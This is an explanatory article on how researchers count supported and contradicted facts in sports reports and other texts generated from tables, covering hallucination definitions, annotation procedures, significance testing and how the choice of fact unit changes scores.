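# Counting supported and contradicted facts in text that language models write from tables

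## What are supported and contradicted facts?

Data-to-text generation is the automatic writing of prose from structured data, such as a spreadsheet, a database or the statistics of a sports game. To measure how accurate the prose is, researchers ask people to compare it with the data, called the source table, and count the supported and contradicted facts. Supported facts are statements that agree with the source table, and contradicted facts are statements that the table shows to be wrong.

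Most of this research has used sports box scores as source tables. A basketball box score has a row for each player and team and a column for each statistic, such as points, rebounds, assists, shots made and shots attempted. Each cell is a record with an entity (Dwight Howard), a type (points) and a value (26). One professional game yields several hundred records, and a newspaper-style report mentions a few dozen at most, so a report-writing program has to choose which facts to include as well as how to word them.

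Older programs fill in templates, so their numbers come straight from the table and are nearly always right, but their prose is stiff. A neural language model instead writes word by word, each time picking a word that is likely given the table and the words so far. This easily produces fluent text, but a likely word can be the wrong one. When Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) tested several neural systems on basketball in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, one system wrote, in idiomatic sports prose, that the Rockets "were able to out-rebound the Rockets 49-49". Most errors are harder to spot. In *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*, Puduppully and Lapata (2021) describe a report in which their own model wrote that the Lakers made 30 percent of their three-point shots. The table had 24 percent, an unusually low figure, and the model had copied the opposing team's 30 instead.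 Nobody could catch this error without the table, and van Deemter (2024) points out in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* that people are more likely to take a falsehood seriously when it is well written.

### An example

Take an invented game. According to the table the Hawks beat the Bulls 110-102, and Lee scored 24 points on 9-of-15 shooting, meaning nine baskets from fifteen attempts. A program writes:

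> Lee scored 24 points on 9-of-15 shooting as the Hawks won 112-102, their third win in a row.

Lee's 24 points, his 9-of-15 shooting and the Hawks' win are supported facts. The table doesn't need to contain the word "won", because the win follows from the Hawks scoring 110 and their opponents 102. "Won by eight" would also be supported for the same reason. The score of 112-102 is a contradicted fact, because the Hawks' score in the table is 110.

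The third win in a row belongs to neither group. The table covers a single game and gives no grounds for confirming or refuting a winning streak, which makes the streak an unsupported fact. Many real box scores also list each team's wins and losses for the season, but even that would rarely help, because the totals leave out the order in which the games fell. (It would help with a team that had only one win to its name.)

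The three classes can be defined logically. A statement is supported if it follows from the table, contradicted if its negation follows from the table, and unsupported if neither does. Van Deemter classifies generated texts using the same relations, but he applies them to a whole output at once. The sentence about Lee then contradicts the table and lands in the same class as a sentence with every number wrong. Van Deemter acknowledges that the logical relation cannot measure how much information a text has added or left out. Counting individual facts gives at least a rough measure of how much is right and how much is wrong, but it requires deciding where one fact ends and the next begins.

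### Agreement with the table and truth in the world

If the Hawks really had won their two previous games, the streak would be true but still unsupported. Researchers call agreement with the source faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality. But Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that some authors take the source as the standard of fact, so for them the two words mean the same thing.

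A fact can also contradict its table and still be true. This would happen in the report about Lee if a scorekeeper had typed 110 for a team that actually scored 112. Fact counts measure faithfulness to the table. When the table is accurate, a contradicted fact is also false, so the choice between measuring faithfulness and measuring truth matters mainly for unsupported facts.

In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) judge text against reality instead of the input data. Their annotators mark untrue statements and can use any website to check them. For example, a system with no information about the schedule wrote that the Phoenix Suns' next game would be away to the Boston Celtics. Thomson and Reiter call this "pure hallucination", but they would not count it as an error if the Suns did play in Boston next. Similarly, the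 data for a Memphis Grizzlies game contain the word "home" but no location. A report that places the game in Memphis always goes beyond the data, but it is wrong only on the rare occasions when the team plays a home game elsewhere. Thomson and Reiter think that users care about real errors. They also note that, under this standard, annotators who know basketball don't have to check whether facts they know to be true appear in the system's input.

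This position is reasonable, and probably the better one for a reader of one particular report. It is weaker for judging the program that wrote the report, because a true statement that the program had no basis for is luck, and a similar statement about the next game may be false. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how often such unsupported statements were true in news summaries. Trained annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four neural systems and by journalists. More than 90 percent of the hallucinations that brought in material from outside the article were erroneous. That figure should not be applied to current models, which contain far more knowledge about the world than those of 2020. Even in that study, the systems built on pretrained models had the largest share of additions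 that were true.

### The senses of "hallucination"

According to Ji and colleagues, "hallucination" was originally a positive term in computer vision for inventing useful detail, for example to sharpen a blurred image. Machine translation researchers then used it for translations that had nothing to do with the source text, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). The term later spread to summaries and to texts written from tables, and its meaning changed with each new use.

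Maynez and colleagues use the term "hallucination" for any stretch of text that the source does not support, whether or not it is true. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the source and extrinsic if it brings in material from outside. Both terms are still used, but their meaning has changed. For example, Maynez and colleagues class one system's phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic because it combines words and ideas from the article, although the article neither confirms nor contradicts that Khan had been mayor. Ji and colleagues instead call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. In their basketball examples, a win-loss record of 18-4 is intrinsic because the table has 18-5, while "Houston has won two straight games" is extrinsic.

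To settle the matter, Liu and colleagues want everyone to name a reference world, which is whatever counts as the truth, such as a document, a database or the real world. Each claim in a text is then true, false or unknown relative to that reference, and the text contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Unknown claims do not count. Puduppully and Lapata use "hallucination" in nearly the opposite way. In their instructions to annotators, they call unsupported facts "hallucinations", which are to be ignored, and use a separate term for contradicted facts.

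Applied to the two doubtful parts of the example sentence, with an accurate table as the source, these usages give the following verdicts.

| Usage | "112-102" | "third win in a row", if true | "third win in a row", if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | hallucination | hallucination, though factual | hallucination |
| Ji and colleagues | intrinsic hallucination | extrinsic hallucination | extrinsic hallucination |
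| Liu and colleagues, table as reference world | hallucination | unknown | unknown |
| Puduppully and Lapata, annotators' instructions | contradicted fact | hallucination | hallucination |
| Thomson and Reiter | error | no error | error |

Newer papers still categorise these errors differently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with world knowledge or cannot be verified against it, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the material supplied to the model. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) makes much the same division. Under it, a true claim about a winning streak that is missing from the table is only a faithfulness hallucination, while a false one is both kinds. *Tree-of-Text* (2026), which prompts language models to write sports reports, marks errors and information not found in the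 tables with the same colour in its sample texts, so the marking does not distinguish contradicted facts from unsupported ones. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, would go further and include statements that are literally true but mislead the reader. He also objects to treating hallucination as a yes-or-no property, because some errors do far more harm than others.

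A claim that a technique has halved hallucinations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how "hallucination" was defined. The sentence about Lee contains one or two hallucinations depending on the definition, and two definitions that both give a count of one may pick out different parts of the sentence. The terms "contradicted" and "unsupported" distinguish the two cases.

### Where the two counts came from

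Wiseman and colleagues first counted supported and contradicted facts in sports reports in a 2017 paper, to check a computer program. Their paper also introduced RotoWire, a dataset of about 4,900 professionally written reports on NBA basketball games, averaging 337 words, each paired with its box score. Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2019) introduced a similar, larger dataset, MLB, in *Data-to-text Generation with Entity Modeling*. It contains about 26,000 baseball reports from ESPN, averaging 542 words, with box scores and play-by-play records.

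Wiseman and colleagues found that BLEU, the usual automatic score, mainly rewarded fluency. BLEU measures how many words and phrases a generated text shares with a human-written one. Their alternative relies on extracting facts from a text, which they observed is easier than writing the text. A program pairs every name in a sentence with every number in it and predicts which statistic, if any, each pair expresses. It then looks up the resulting records in the table. The metric, called relation generation, consists of the number of extracted records that are in the table and their share of all extracted records, which is the precision.

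On the example sentence, a program that worked perfectly would extract four records: Lee with 24 points, Lee with 9 shots made, Lee with 15 shots attempted, and the Hawks with 112 points. Three of them are in the table, so the count is 3 and the precision is 75 percent. Some later papers instead count all the extracted records, which would give 4 here. The program would not extract the number 102, because it belongs to the Bulls and the sentence never names them. It would also leave out "won", which has no number attached, and the streak, which has no column in the table.

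The real program labelled over 90 percent of the pairs correctly on held-out data and recovered about 60 percent of the facts that the tables could support. Because it made mistakes, Wiseman and colleagues tested whether people would agree with its ranking of the systems. They recruited raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them single sentences next to the game's statistics. The raters counted how many facts in each sentence the table supported and how many it contradicted. The study covered 20 games with 20 sentences each.

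The table below shows their average counts per sentence and the program's precision on the development data. The column between them gives factual precision, which is the number of supported facts divided by the number of supported plus contradicted facts. "Copy" systems can copy values directly from the table. "Reconstruction" is an extra training objective that trains the network to retain the table's contents, and TVD is a further term in that objective.

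| Text | Supported | Contradicted | Factual precision (raters) | Relation generation precision (program) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 2.04 | 0.70 | 74% | 92% |
| Joint copy | 1.65 | 2.31 | 42% | 48% |
| Joint copy + reconstruction | 2.33 | 1.83 | 56% | 58% |
| Joint copy + reconstruction + TVD | 2.43 | 1.16 | 68% | 61% |
| Conditional copy | 3.05 | 1.48 | 67% | 69% |

The two methods agree fairly well on the neural systems, except on the order of the top two, which are nearly tied in the raters' figures. The program's exact values are less reliable than its ranking. *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018) later reported a bug in the code that computed the metrics and used a corrected version for its own scores.

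Three of the four neural systems produced more supported facts per sentence than the journalists did in the human-written reports, so a high supported count alone doesn't mean a report is better. The raters also counted 0.70 contradicted facts per sentence in the journalists' reports, which is hard to believe. Some of these facts were presumably just unsupported, but raters could only count facts as supported or contradicted.

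Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, found that about 40 percent of the content of RotoWire's human-written reports cannot be traced to the box score. In 30 reports he checked by hand, he classified 157 such passages. The largest group, 69, concerned history, such as recent games and career highs, and another 33 concerned the teams' schedules. A model trained on these reports learns to write similar sentences without having the information behind them. Relation generation does not penalise these sentences, because the program finds no record in them to look up.

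## How does an annotator turn a text into two counts?

Wiseman and colleagues had their raters count facts one sentence at a time. Puduppully and colleagues adopted the procedure in 2019, and in 2021 Puduppully and Lapata used a slightly smaller version to test a new report-writing system. Later studies have copied the 2021 design. Two other laboratories have also repeated it, and their papers include many details missing from the original.

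### The texts

Puduppully and Lapata took 20 basketball games and 20 baseball games from the test portions of RotoWire and MLB, which the systems had not seen in training. For each game they had five reports, each from a different source. The basketball sources were:

- Gold, the human-written report in the dataset.
- Templ, a template system by Wiseman and colleagues. It produces a sentence about the two teams, a sentence about each of the six highest scorers, and a closing sentence about the next games.
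- ED+CC, an improved version of conditional copy, the best of the neural systems from 2017.
- RBF-2020, a neural system by Clément Rebuffel and colleagues that decides which players and teams to attend to, and which statistics of each. It had the best results on RotoWire at the time.
- Macro, the system that Puduppully and Lapata were testing. It first plans which players, teams or events each paragraph will cover, and then writes the report from the plan.

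For baseball, an earlier neural system called ENT replaced RBF-2020, and the template system was a different one that also described individual plays. All the neural systems were trained on sports reports and the matching statistics, and none was a general-purpose language model.

The basketball template always ends by saying that one team will next host the Dallas Mavericks and the other will travel to play the Bulls. This is usually false, but the table contains no schedule, so the sentence is unsupported and adds nothing to either count. Templ's very low number of contradicted facts therefore doesn't mean that its reports are true.

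Puduppully and Lapata gave raters four randomly chosen sentences from each report rather than the whole report, which made 80 sentences per source for each sport. Each task contained the four sentences from one report and the statistics of its game. Three people did each task, so 40 games and five sources led to 600 completed tasks. Each source received 240 sentence ratings per sport, compared with 600 in 2019, when Puduppully and colleagues used 30 games per sport and five raters per report.

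### The raters and their instructions

The raters were 131 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They had to live in one of six English-speaking countries, have completed at least 1,000 tasks, and have had more than 98 percent of their work approved by earlier clients. This screening may have become too weak. González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and Bugarín-Diz (2023) applied the same requirements in *Some lessons learned reproducing human evaluation of a data-to-text system*, and an experienced worker wrote to warn them that a minimum of 1,000 tasks would bring terrible results and that they should ask for 10,000.

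Workers did not have to know basketball or baseball. They received a cheat sheet that explained the tables' columns and gave example sentences. Puduppully's doctoral thesis, *Data-to-text Generation with Neural Planning* (2021), includes the full instructions, which are about four pages long for basketball and ten for baseball. A cheat sheet may not be enough. Watson and Gkatzia (2023), in *Unveiling NLG Human-Evaluation Reproducibility*, report that many of their participants disagreed that the task needed no prior knowledge, because they had to look up phrases. Others were unsure what counted as a "fact". Puduppully and Lapata required familiarity with game reports in a separate study of writing quality, but checking a baseball statistic seems to need it at least as much.

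For each sentence, the worker counted the facts that the tables supported and the facts that they contradicted, and ignored any others. For the invented sentence about Lee and the Hawks, a worker would enter 3 supported facts and 1 contradicted fact, and leave out the winning streak.

The form makes this last step harder. According to González-Corbelle and colleagues, the labels next to each sentence were "Correct facts in sentence" and "Incorrect facts in sentence". A worker who can't find the winning streak in the table might reasonably enter it as incorrect, especially after a few dozen sentences.

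### Steps missing from the published paper

The two repetitions belong to ReproHum, a project in which about twenty laboratories repeat published human evaluations. *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023) explains that the laboratories could not contact the original researchers directly. The organisers collected the materials and passed on questions. Puduppully and Lapata answered all of them and supplied the sampled sentences, the web form and the script that computed the results.

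The form had two dropdown menus per sentence, each running from 0 to 20. The researchers published the tasks in small batches and checked the answers after each batch. According to González-Corbelle and colleagues, a worker failed the check if their two numbers for any sentence added up to 20 or more, because no sentence contained anywhere near 20 facts. The researchers then discarded the worker's answers for that task and had someone else do it. They also barred the worker from further tasks, but still paid for the work so that the worker's reputation on the platform did not suffer.

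This check catches most workers who pick numbers at random from both menus, because they have about a 95 percent chance of reaching 20 on at least one of the four sentences. But a worker who enters plausible answers, such as 3 and 1, for every sentence without reading any of them will always pass. The check also doesn't test whether a worker understood the table. Watson and Gkatzia give the limit as more than 20 facts, so the two laboratories would have treated a total of exactly 20 differently. This can't have mattered much, but it shows how easily a procedure changes when it isn't in the paper.

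Pay and working time are also missing. In a follow-up study by the same research group, *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning* (2022), workers earned an average of $0.35 per task, which the paper describes as more than the US minimum wage. A worker would have to finish each task in under three minutes to earn the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour at that rate. González-Corbelle and colleagues found that people new to the fact-counting task took about four minutes, and they paid £0.73 per task, based on that time and the UK living wage. Experienced workers may be faster, and the $0.35 may be an average that includes other kinds of task. Still, payment per task encourages workers to hurry, and the check gives them little reason to be careful.

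### Are the averages per sentence or per text?

A source's score is the average, per sentence, of the numbers that workers entered for it. Macro, for example, has an average of 4.00 supported facts per sentence. Puduppully and Lapata describe these scores in a caption as facts "in game summaries", which could be misread as the number in a whole report or in the four sampled sentences together.

Templ's average of 7.57 supported facts is the easiest to check. Each sentence Templ writes about a player contains eight values from the table: points, rebounds, and the shots made and attempted for each of three kinds of shot. A report has six of these sentences, and the extraction program that Puduppully and Lapata also used found 54.3 correct records in the average Templ report. An average of 7.57 is therefore consistent with one sentence but far too low for four.

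The reported averages also fit 240 sentence ratings better than 60 task totals. Puduppully and Lapata report an average of 0.91 contradicted facts for ED+CC in basketball. If each of the 60 tasks had contributed one total, the average could have been 0.90 (54 divided by 60) or 0.92 (55 divided by 60), but not 0.91. With 240 sentence ratings, 218 contradicted facts give 0.91. Watson and Gkatzia, who ran the original analysis code on their own workers' answers, report an average of 4.9458, which is 1,187 divided by 240 and cannot come from 60 whole numbers. Belz and Thomson also list the study as having 80 sentences per system.

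The unit can still change within a single study. González-Corbelle and colleagues report averages per sentence, but they calculated agreement between workers after adding up the counts for the four sentences in each task.

### What "significantly different" means

Even if all five sources were equally accurate, their averages would differ somewhat, because sentences and raters vary. Puduppully and Lapata therefore ran a one-way analysis of variance, which compares the variation between sources with the variation within each source. If each source has *n* answers, the test calculates

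F = *n* × (variance of the five averages) ÷ (average variance of the answers within a source)

F is around 1 when only chance separates the sources, and tends to be larger when there are real differences. A large F doesn't show which sources differ, so Puduppully and Lapata followed it with Tukey's "honestly significant difference" test, which compares every pair. Five sources make ten pairs. Ten independent tests, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, would have a 40 percent risk of at least one. Tukey's test uses a stricter threshold that keeps the risk for all ten pairs together at 5 percent. Two averages are significantly different if the gap between them exceeds

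*q* × √(*s*² ÷ *n*)

where *s*² is the average variance within a source and *q* is about 3.9 for five sources. For example, suppose that the test uses one average per task, so that *n* is 60, and that these averages have a standard deviation of 1. Two sources then have to differ by about half a fact per sentence.

In the results table, an asterisk marks each source that differs significantly from Macro, so it depends on Macro's average as well as the source's own. *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning* has the same averages for the 2021 basketball sources, but compares them with a newer system, SeqPlan. This changed the asterisks for RBF-2020 and Gold (the journalists), though their reports stayed the same. RBF-2020's average of 5.08 supported facts had an asterisk when compared with Macro's 4.00, but not with SeqPlan's 4.84. Gold's 3.63 had no asterisk in 2021 and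 gained one in 2022.

Puduppully and Lapata call two sources "comparable" when the test finds no significant difference. That word is too strong, because with 20 games per sport the test can easily miss a real difference. They don't explain how they chose the number of games.

The test also assumes that the answers are independent, and they aren't. All 60 tasks for a source in one sport come from only 20 reports, and the three people who did the same task read the same four sentences. Workers could also do as many different tasks as they liked. If someone who counts generously did many of the tasks for one source, that source's average would go up. Wiseman and colleagues allowed for such habits by including the rater's identity as a second factor in their analysis, which a one-way analysis can't do.

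### Reading whole reports instead

In *Tree-of-Text*, the 2026 study of reports by language models, annotators also counted supported and contradicted facts, but they read whole reports. Its averages are therefore per report, so its figure of 9.00 supported facts for human-written basketball reports can't be compared directly with the 3.63 in the 2021 study.

Changing the unit from the sentence to the report can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A writes 10-sentence reports that average 4 supported and 0.3 contradicted facts per sentence, while system B writes 20-sentence reports that average 3 and 0.2. System A has more of both kinds of fact per sentence, but system B has more of both per report, with 60 supported and 4 contradicted facts against A's 40 and 3.

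| | Supported per sentence | Contradicted per sentence | Supported per report | Contradicted per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 | 0.3 | 40 | 3 |
| System B | 3 | 0.2 | 60 | 4 |

A has more of both kinds of fact per sentence, but B has more of both per report. Packing more facts into each sentence raises the count per sentence, while writing at length raises the count per report. Both counts are valid, but a reader who wants to know how many errors to expect in a report needs the count per report.

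Annotators who read whole reports also catch errors that they would miss in single sentences. *Generation Challenges* (2021) gives an example from a generated report on a game between the Memphis Grizzlies and the Phoenix Suns. One sentence has Marc Gasol leading the Grizzlies with 18 points, and the next begins "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". An annotator who reads both will notice that the report has put Thomas on the wrong team, since he played for the Suns. One who reads only the second sentence will find his 15 points in the box score and count a supported fact. A sampled sentence may also begin with "He" when the player's name is in the sentence before, and the annotator may then have no way to look up the numbers.

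On the other hand, annotators probably count less thoroughly when they have to get through a whole report. In 2021, annotators rating single sentences counted 7.57 supported facts per sentence for Templ. That would come to about 61 for an eight-sentence report, slightly more than the 54.3 records that the extraction program found. In *Tree-of-Text*'s basketball reports, the program found 34.68 correct records per report, but the annotators counted only 13.33 supported facts. The programs and samples of games differed, and the annotators may have treated several numbers as one fact. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the report annotators skipped some facts or grouped them more coarsely than the sentence raters did.

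Whole reports take longer to read, so researchers tend to collect fewer ratings. *Tree-of-Text* used three university-educated annotators, who first had to take a qualification test, and ten games per dataset, which should give 30 ratings per average. But every average in its results is a multiple of 1/9, such as 3.78 (34/9) or 0.44 (4/9), and neither of these can be the average of 30 whole numbers. Each average appears to come from nine ratings, compared with 240 ratings of shorter texts in the 2021 study.

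## What counts as one fact?

The raters in the 2021 study had example sentences, but the task description that González-Corbelle and colleagues reproduce does not define a fact. In the follow-up study, *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning*, the examples came with "the correct count" of facts. But the correct count depends on how a sentence is divided, and the sentence about Lee and the Hawks can be divided in several ways.

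| Way of dividing the sentence | Supported | Contradicted | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number and the result separately | 5 (24 points, 9 made, 15 attempted, the Hawks' win, the Bulls' 102) | 1 (the Hawks' 112) | 83% |
| Shooting figures together, score together | 3 (24 points, 9-of-15, the win) | 1 (112-102) | 75% |
| One fact per clause | 1 (Lee's scoring and shooting) | 1 (a 112-102 win) | 50% |

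The earlier figures of 3 supported facts and 1 contradicted fact came from the middle row. The winning streak is unsupported, so it isn't counted in any of the three rows. Nothing in the sentence makes one row more correct than the others, yet the supported count varies from 1 to 5. The contradicted count stays at 1 because splitting the sentence more finely yields more correct details around an isolated error but no more errors.

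### How the split changes precision

A fact made up of several details is only supported if every detail is right, so one wrong number spoils the correct details next to it. Suppose a text has *n* details, *e* of them wrong, and an annotator groups them into facts of *k* details each. That makes *n*/*k* facts. If every error falls in a different fact, *e* facts are wrong. If the errors fill whole facts, only *e*/*k* are wrong. Factual precision therefore lies between

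1 − *ke*/*n* and 1 − *e*/*n*

The second value is the precision when every detail counts separately, so grouping details into facts of equal size can lower precision but never raise it. The sentence about Lee has six details, one of them wrong. In groups of three, its precision drops from 83 to 50 percent, the lowest value possible. (Facts of unequal size can raise precision. If three wrong shooting figures form one fact and three correct numbers stand alone, it goes from 50 to 75 percent.)

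The way text is split into facts can also separate two systems that are otherwise tied. Suppose two reports each have 30 details, 6 of them wrong. If each detail counts as one fact, both have a precision of 80 percent. If each group of three details counts as one fact, and one error makes the whole group wrong, a report with all its errors in two groups still has 80 percent, while one with its errors in six different groups has 40 percent.

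Programs that split text into facts can produce very different totals from the same text. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, compared three of them on 200 answers by GPT-4. RefChecker, which writes each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, extracted 5,198 facts. VeriScore, which writes each fact as a full sentence with its modifiers, extracted 10,686. TriQua, their own program, extracted 10,032, or 15,216 when each modifier counted separately. RefChecker has smaller units than VeriScore but extracted about half as many, so it presumably left out a lot of material that didn't fit its format. On 157 short biographies, which are simpler texts, the RefChecker and VeriScore totals differed by less than 10 percent.

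Liu, Thoma and Rettinger object to VeriScore's long facts because one wrong modifier, such as a wrong year, makes the whole fact wrong. TriQua scores the core statement and each modifier separately. If Lee scored 24 points as a starter, "Lee scored 24 points off the bench" has one correct part and one incorrect part. On the biographies, precision calculated this way differed from the human annotators' figure by an average of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.092 when each fact was scored as a whole. However, this comparison favours fine splitting because the human figures were also based on short facts with one piece of information each.

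### Calculated facts

The sentence "Lee led all scorers with 24 points" could be counted as one fact or two. The box score lists Lee's 24 points, but no cell shows who led all scorers, so an annotator has to compare Lee's total with everyone else's. If a teammate scored 26, an annotator who sees one fact will count it as contradicted. An annotator who sees two will count one supported fact, that Lee scored 24, and one contradicted fact, that Lee led all scorers.

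Thomson and Reiter ran into this problem when a system wrote that a player "led the bench", although he had started the game and played badly. Some annotators marked one error, while others marked two because he neither led nor came off the bench.

A calculated fact may also add nothing new. In "the Hawks won 110-102, by eight points", the margin follows from the score, so annotators could reasonably count it or leave it out. If the table gives that score but the text says "the Hawks won 112-102, by ten points", the margin matches the score in the text but not the table, and annotators have to decide whether to count one mistake or two.

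### Repeated facts

For their automatic metrics, Puduppully and Lapata count a fact every time it appears. The earlier code dropped duplicates, which they say "artificially inflates the performance" of systems that repeat themselves. In one baseball report, their own system wrote twice that the Red Sox loaded the bases with one out in the fifth inning.

TriQua counts repeated units only once, which brought its scores slightly closer to the human scores. But the program creates this repetition, not the writer. If a sentence says that Ronaldo won two trophies while playing for Corinthians, TriQua may extract two facts, one per trophy, each with "played for Corinthians" attached. The sentence mentions the club only once, so counting it twice would be a mistake.

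When people count the facts, the problem is repetition in the text itself. A report that gives Lee's 24 points in two places has one supported fact if annotators count distinct facts and two if they count mentions, which rewards padding. The raters in 2021 saw only four sentences from each report, so they could notice a repetition only if the sample happened to include both sentences.

### Vague words

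If a report says the Hawks "dominated" a game they won by eight points, one annotator may accept the word, another may reject it and a third may decide it isn't a fact. Even technical terms can be vague. Thomson and Reiter's annotators disagreed about the sentence "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage" because some people take the frontcourt to be three players and others two. Thomson and Reiter tried adding a glossary but dropped it, partly because annotators who thought they knew a word might not look it up.

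In Thomson and Reiter's main experiment, three annotators checked 21 basketball reports. After the researchers corrected annotations that broke the guidelines, all three annotators agreed on 124 of the 184 errors in numbers (67 percent), but on only 29 of the 80 errors in ordinary words (36 percent). Vagueness accounts for only some of the disagreement, because when one annotator left an error unmarked, they had usually overlooked it.

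### Implied content

Readers also use what they know to infer things that a text never states. Eisenstadt and Elhadad (2021) examined this in *Evaluation Guidelines to Deal with Implicit Phenomena to Assess Factuality*, using WebNLG, a collection of short texts that are each paired with a few database entries. They took 100 pairs and made another 100 by adding, removing or changing an entry in the data. Two annotators then marked whether each text omitted or added anything. More than half of the pairs raised at least one doubt about what the data justified, and Eisenstadt and Elhadad sorted these doubts into six kinds.

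| Kind of doubt | Example | Occurrences in 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge and redundant data | The text calls Aaron Turner a musician, but the data give only his genre, his bands and similar details | 81 |
| Inference from wording | "Although born in British Hong Kong" suggests that a US national would normally be born in the US | 63 |
| Names that contain information | "Fall Creek Township, Madison County Indiana" includes its own location | 52 |
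| Grouped facts | A list of jobs held one after another reads as if the person held them all at once | 35 |
| Indirect references | "The architect John Smith also built the Opera House" implies that he built the palace in the previous sentence | 12 |
| Units and rounding | The text adds "kilometres" to a number that has no unit in the data | 12 |

Eisenstadt and Elhadad treat the data as if it were another text, and have annotators use world knowledge and common sense when comparing the two. Annotators can therefore accept that Turner is a musician. The approach is sensible, but it makes the count depend on what each annotator knows. A basketball fan who sees six fouls in a player's row will accept that he "fouled out", because six is the NBA limit, but an annotator who has never watched basketball will look for a column with that name and find none. Eisenstadt and Elhadad intended their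 guidelines to produce high agreement, but they report no agreement figure for their two annotators.

### One wrong name

In an example from Thomson and Reiter, Lou Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound, and Solomon Hill had 30 points and 6 rebounds in the same game. A system writes that Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds. This sentence can be read as having two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter tell annotators to choose the reading with the fewest mistakes, so here they would mark only the name as wrong.

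This rule is enough for Thomson and Reiter, who only mark errors. Someone who also counts supported facts has to decide how to count the two numbers. If the name is the error and the numbers count as correct, the sentence has 2 supported facts and 1 contradicted fact, for a precision of 67 percent. If the annotator checks the numbers against Lou Williams's statistics, the sentence has 2 contradicted facts and a precision of 0. The gap grows with the number of statistics in the sentence. The basketball template's sentences about players contain eight values each, so a wrong name could mean one contradicted fact or as many as eight. In such cases, Wiseman and colleagues' extraction program usually reports the numbers as wrong.

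Sometimes two corrections are equally short. "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points" becomes true with a different player or a different team. Either way there is one error, but its location differs. If a report names the wrong team and continues with "they", Thomson and Reiter left open whether the pronoun is a second error. No counting rule works for some sentences. In one report, a player's efforts gave the Suns "a commanding Game 1 loss" and a 118-0 record in a playoff series, although the game wasn't a playoff game.

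### Three doctors counting medical facts

Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues (2021), in *Towards objectively evaluating the quality of generated medical summaries*, measured how much annotators differ when they choose the unit themselves. They took ten clinical reports that each came with a short reference description, and had four systems describe every report, for a total of 40 generated texts. One system copied the first three sentences of the report, another selected sentences from it, and the other two generated new text.

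Moramarco and colleagues had three general practitioners count the "medical facts" in each description. They had considered listing the kinds of fact to look for, but the reports were too varied. Instead, they gave the doctors two worked examples and told them that the definition was vague and "up to your interpretation". The doctors counted the facts in the reference description (*R*), in the generated one (*G*), and in both (*B*), as well as the facts in the generated description that were correct according to the clinical report (*C*). Moramarco and colleagues then calculated four ratios from these counts.

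The table shows the doctors' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the table, "accuracy" means factual precision, while "precision" measures overlap with the reference.

| Measure | Calculation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the reference | *R* | 0.25 |
| Facts in the generated text | *G* | 0.33 |
| Facts in both | *B* | 0.55 |
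| Correct facts in the generated text | *C* | 0.34 |
| Precision | *B*/*G* | 0.87 |
| Recall | *B*/*R* | 0.90 |
| F-score | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.89 |
| Accuracy | *C*/*G* | 0.87 |

To explain the low agreement on the counts, Moramarco and colleagues compared the passages that each doctor had selected as facts, and found that the doctors had divided the text differently. One description is a single sentence about an 83-year-old woman with diabetes who has come in that day to ask for foot care. The first doctor found two facts in it, the patient and her request. The second found five: her age, her diabetes, her sex, that day's visit and the request. The third found three. Moramarco and colleagues say the third doctor generally divided text least finely, though in this example the first doctor did.

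The ratios agree better because the differences in the counts largely cancel out. A doctor who finds twice as many facts in a description also finds about twice as many correct ones, so the ratio stays about the same. Moramarco and colleagues conclude that evaluators can agree on the quality of a text without agreeing on what a fact is.

This seems to conflict with the sentence about Lee, whose precision ranges from 50 to 83 percent depending on the split. The results differ because the medical systems mostly copied phrases or whole sentences from the reports. A copied sentence is usually correct throughout, so its accuracy is 100 percent however finely a doctor divides it. The doctors found only one factual error in all 40 descriptions, a patient whose weight "dropped from 201 pounds to 201 pounds", so the high alpha for accuracy depends on that one mistake. The split seems to have affected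 the score even for that description, since the averages imply that two of the doctors gave it an accuracy of about 0.7 and the third about 0.8.

Precision and recall varied much more between systems, so their high alphas are better evidence that ratios can stay consistent across different ways of counting. But for these measures, too, a copied sentence is likely to match the reference as a whole or not at all. In sports reports, the typical error is one wrong number in an otherwise correct sentence, and the split changes the ratio most in such sentences.

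### Do smaller units raise agreement?

In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) compared judgments of whole summaries with judgments of their parts, using 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, most over 200 words long. In one condition, three annotators rated how faithful each whole summary was, from 1 to 100 for stories and on a five-point scale for articles. In the other, the researchers cut the summaries into short units, often single clauses, and three annotators judged whether the source supported each one. A summary's score was then its share of supported units.

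With clause judgments, the standard deviation between annotators' scores on a 100-point scale fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

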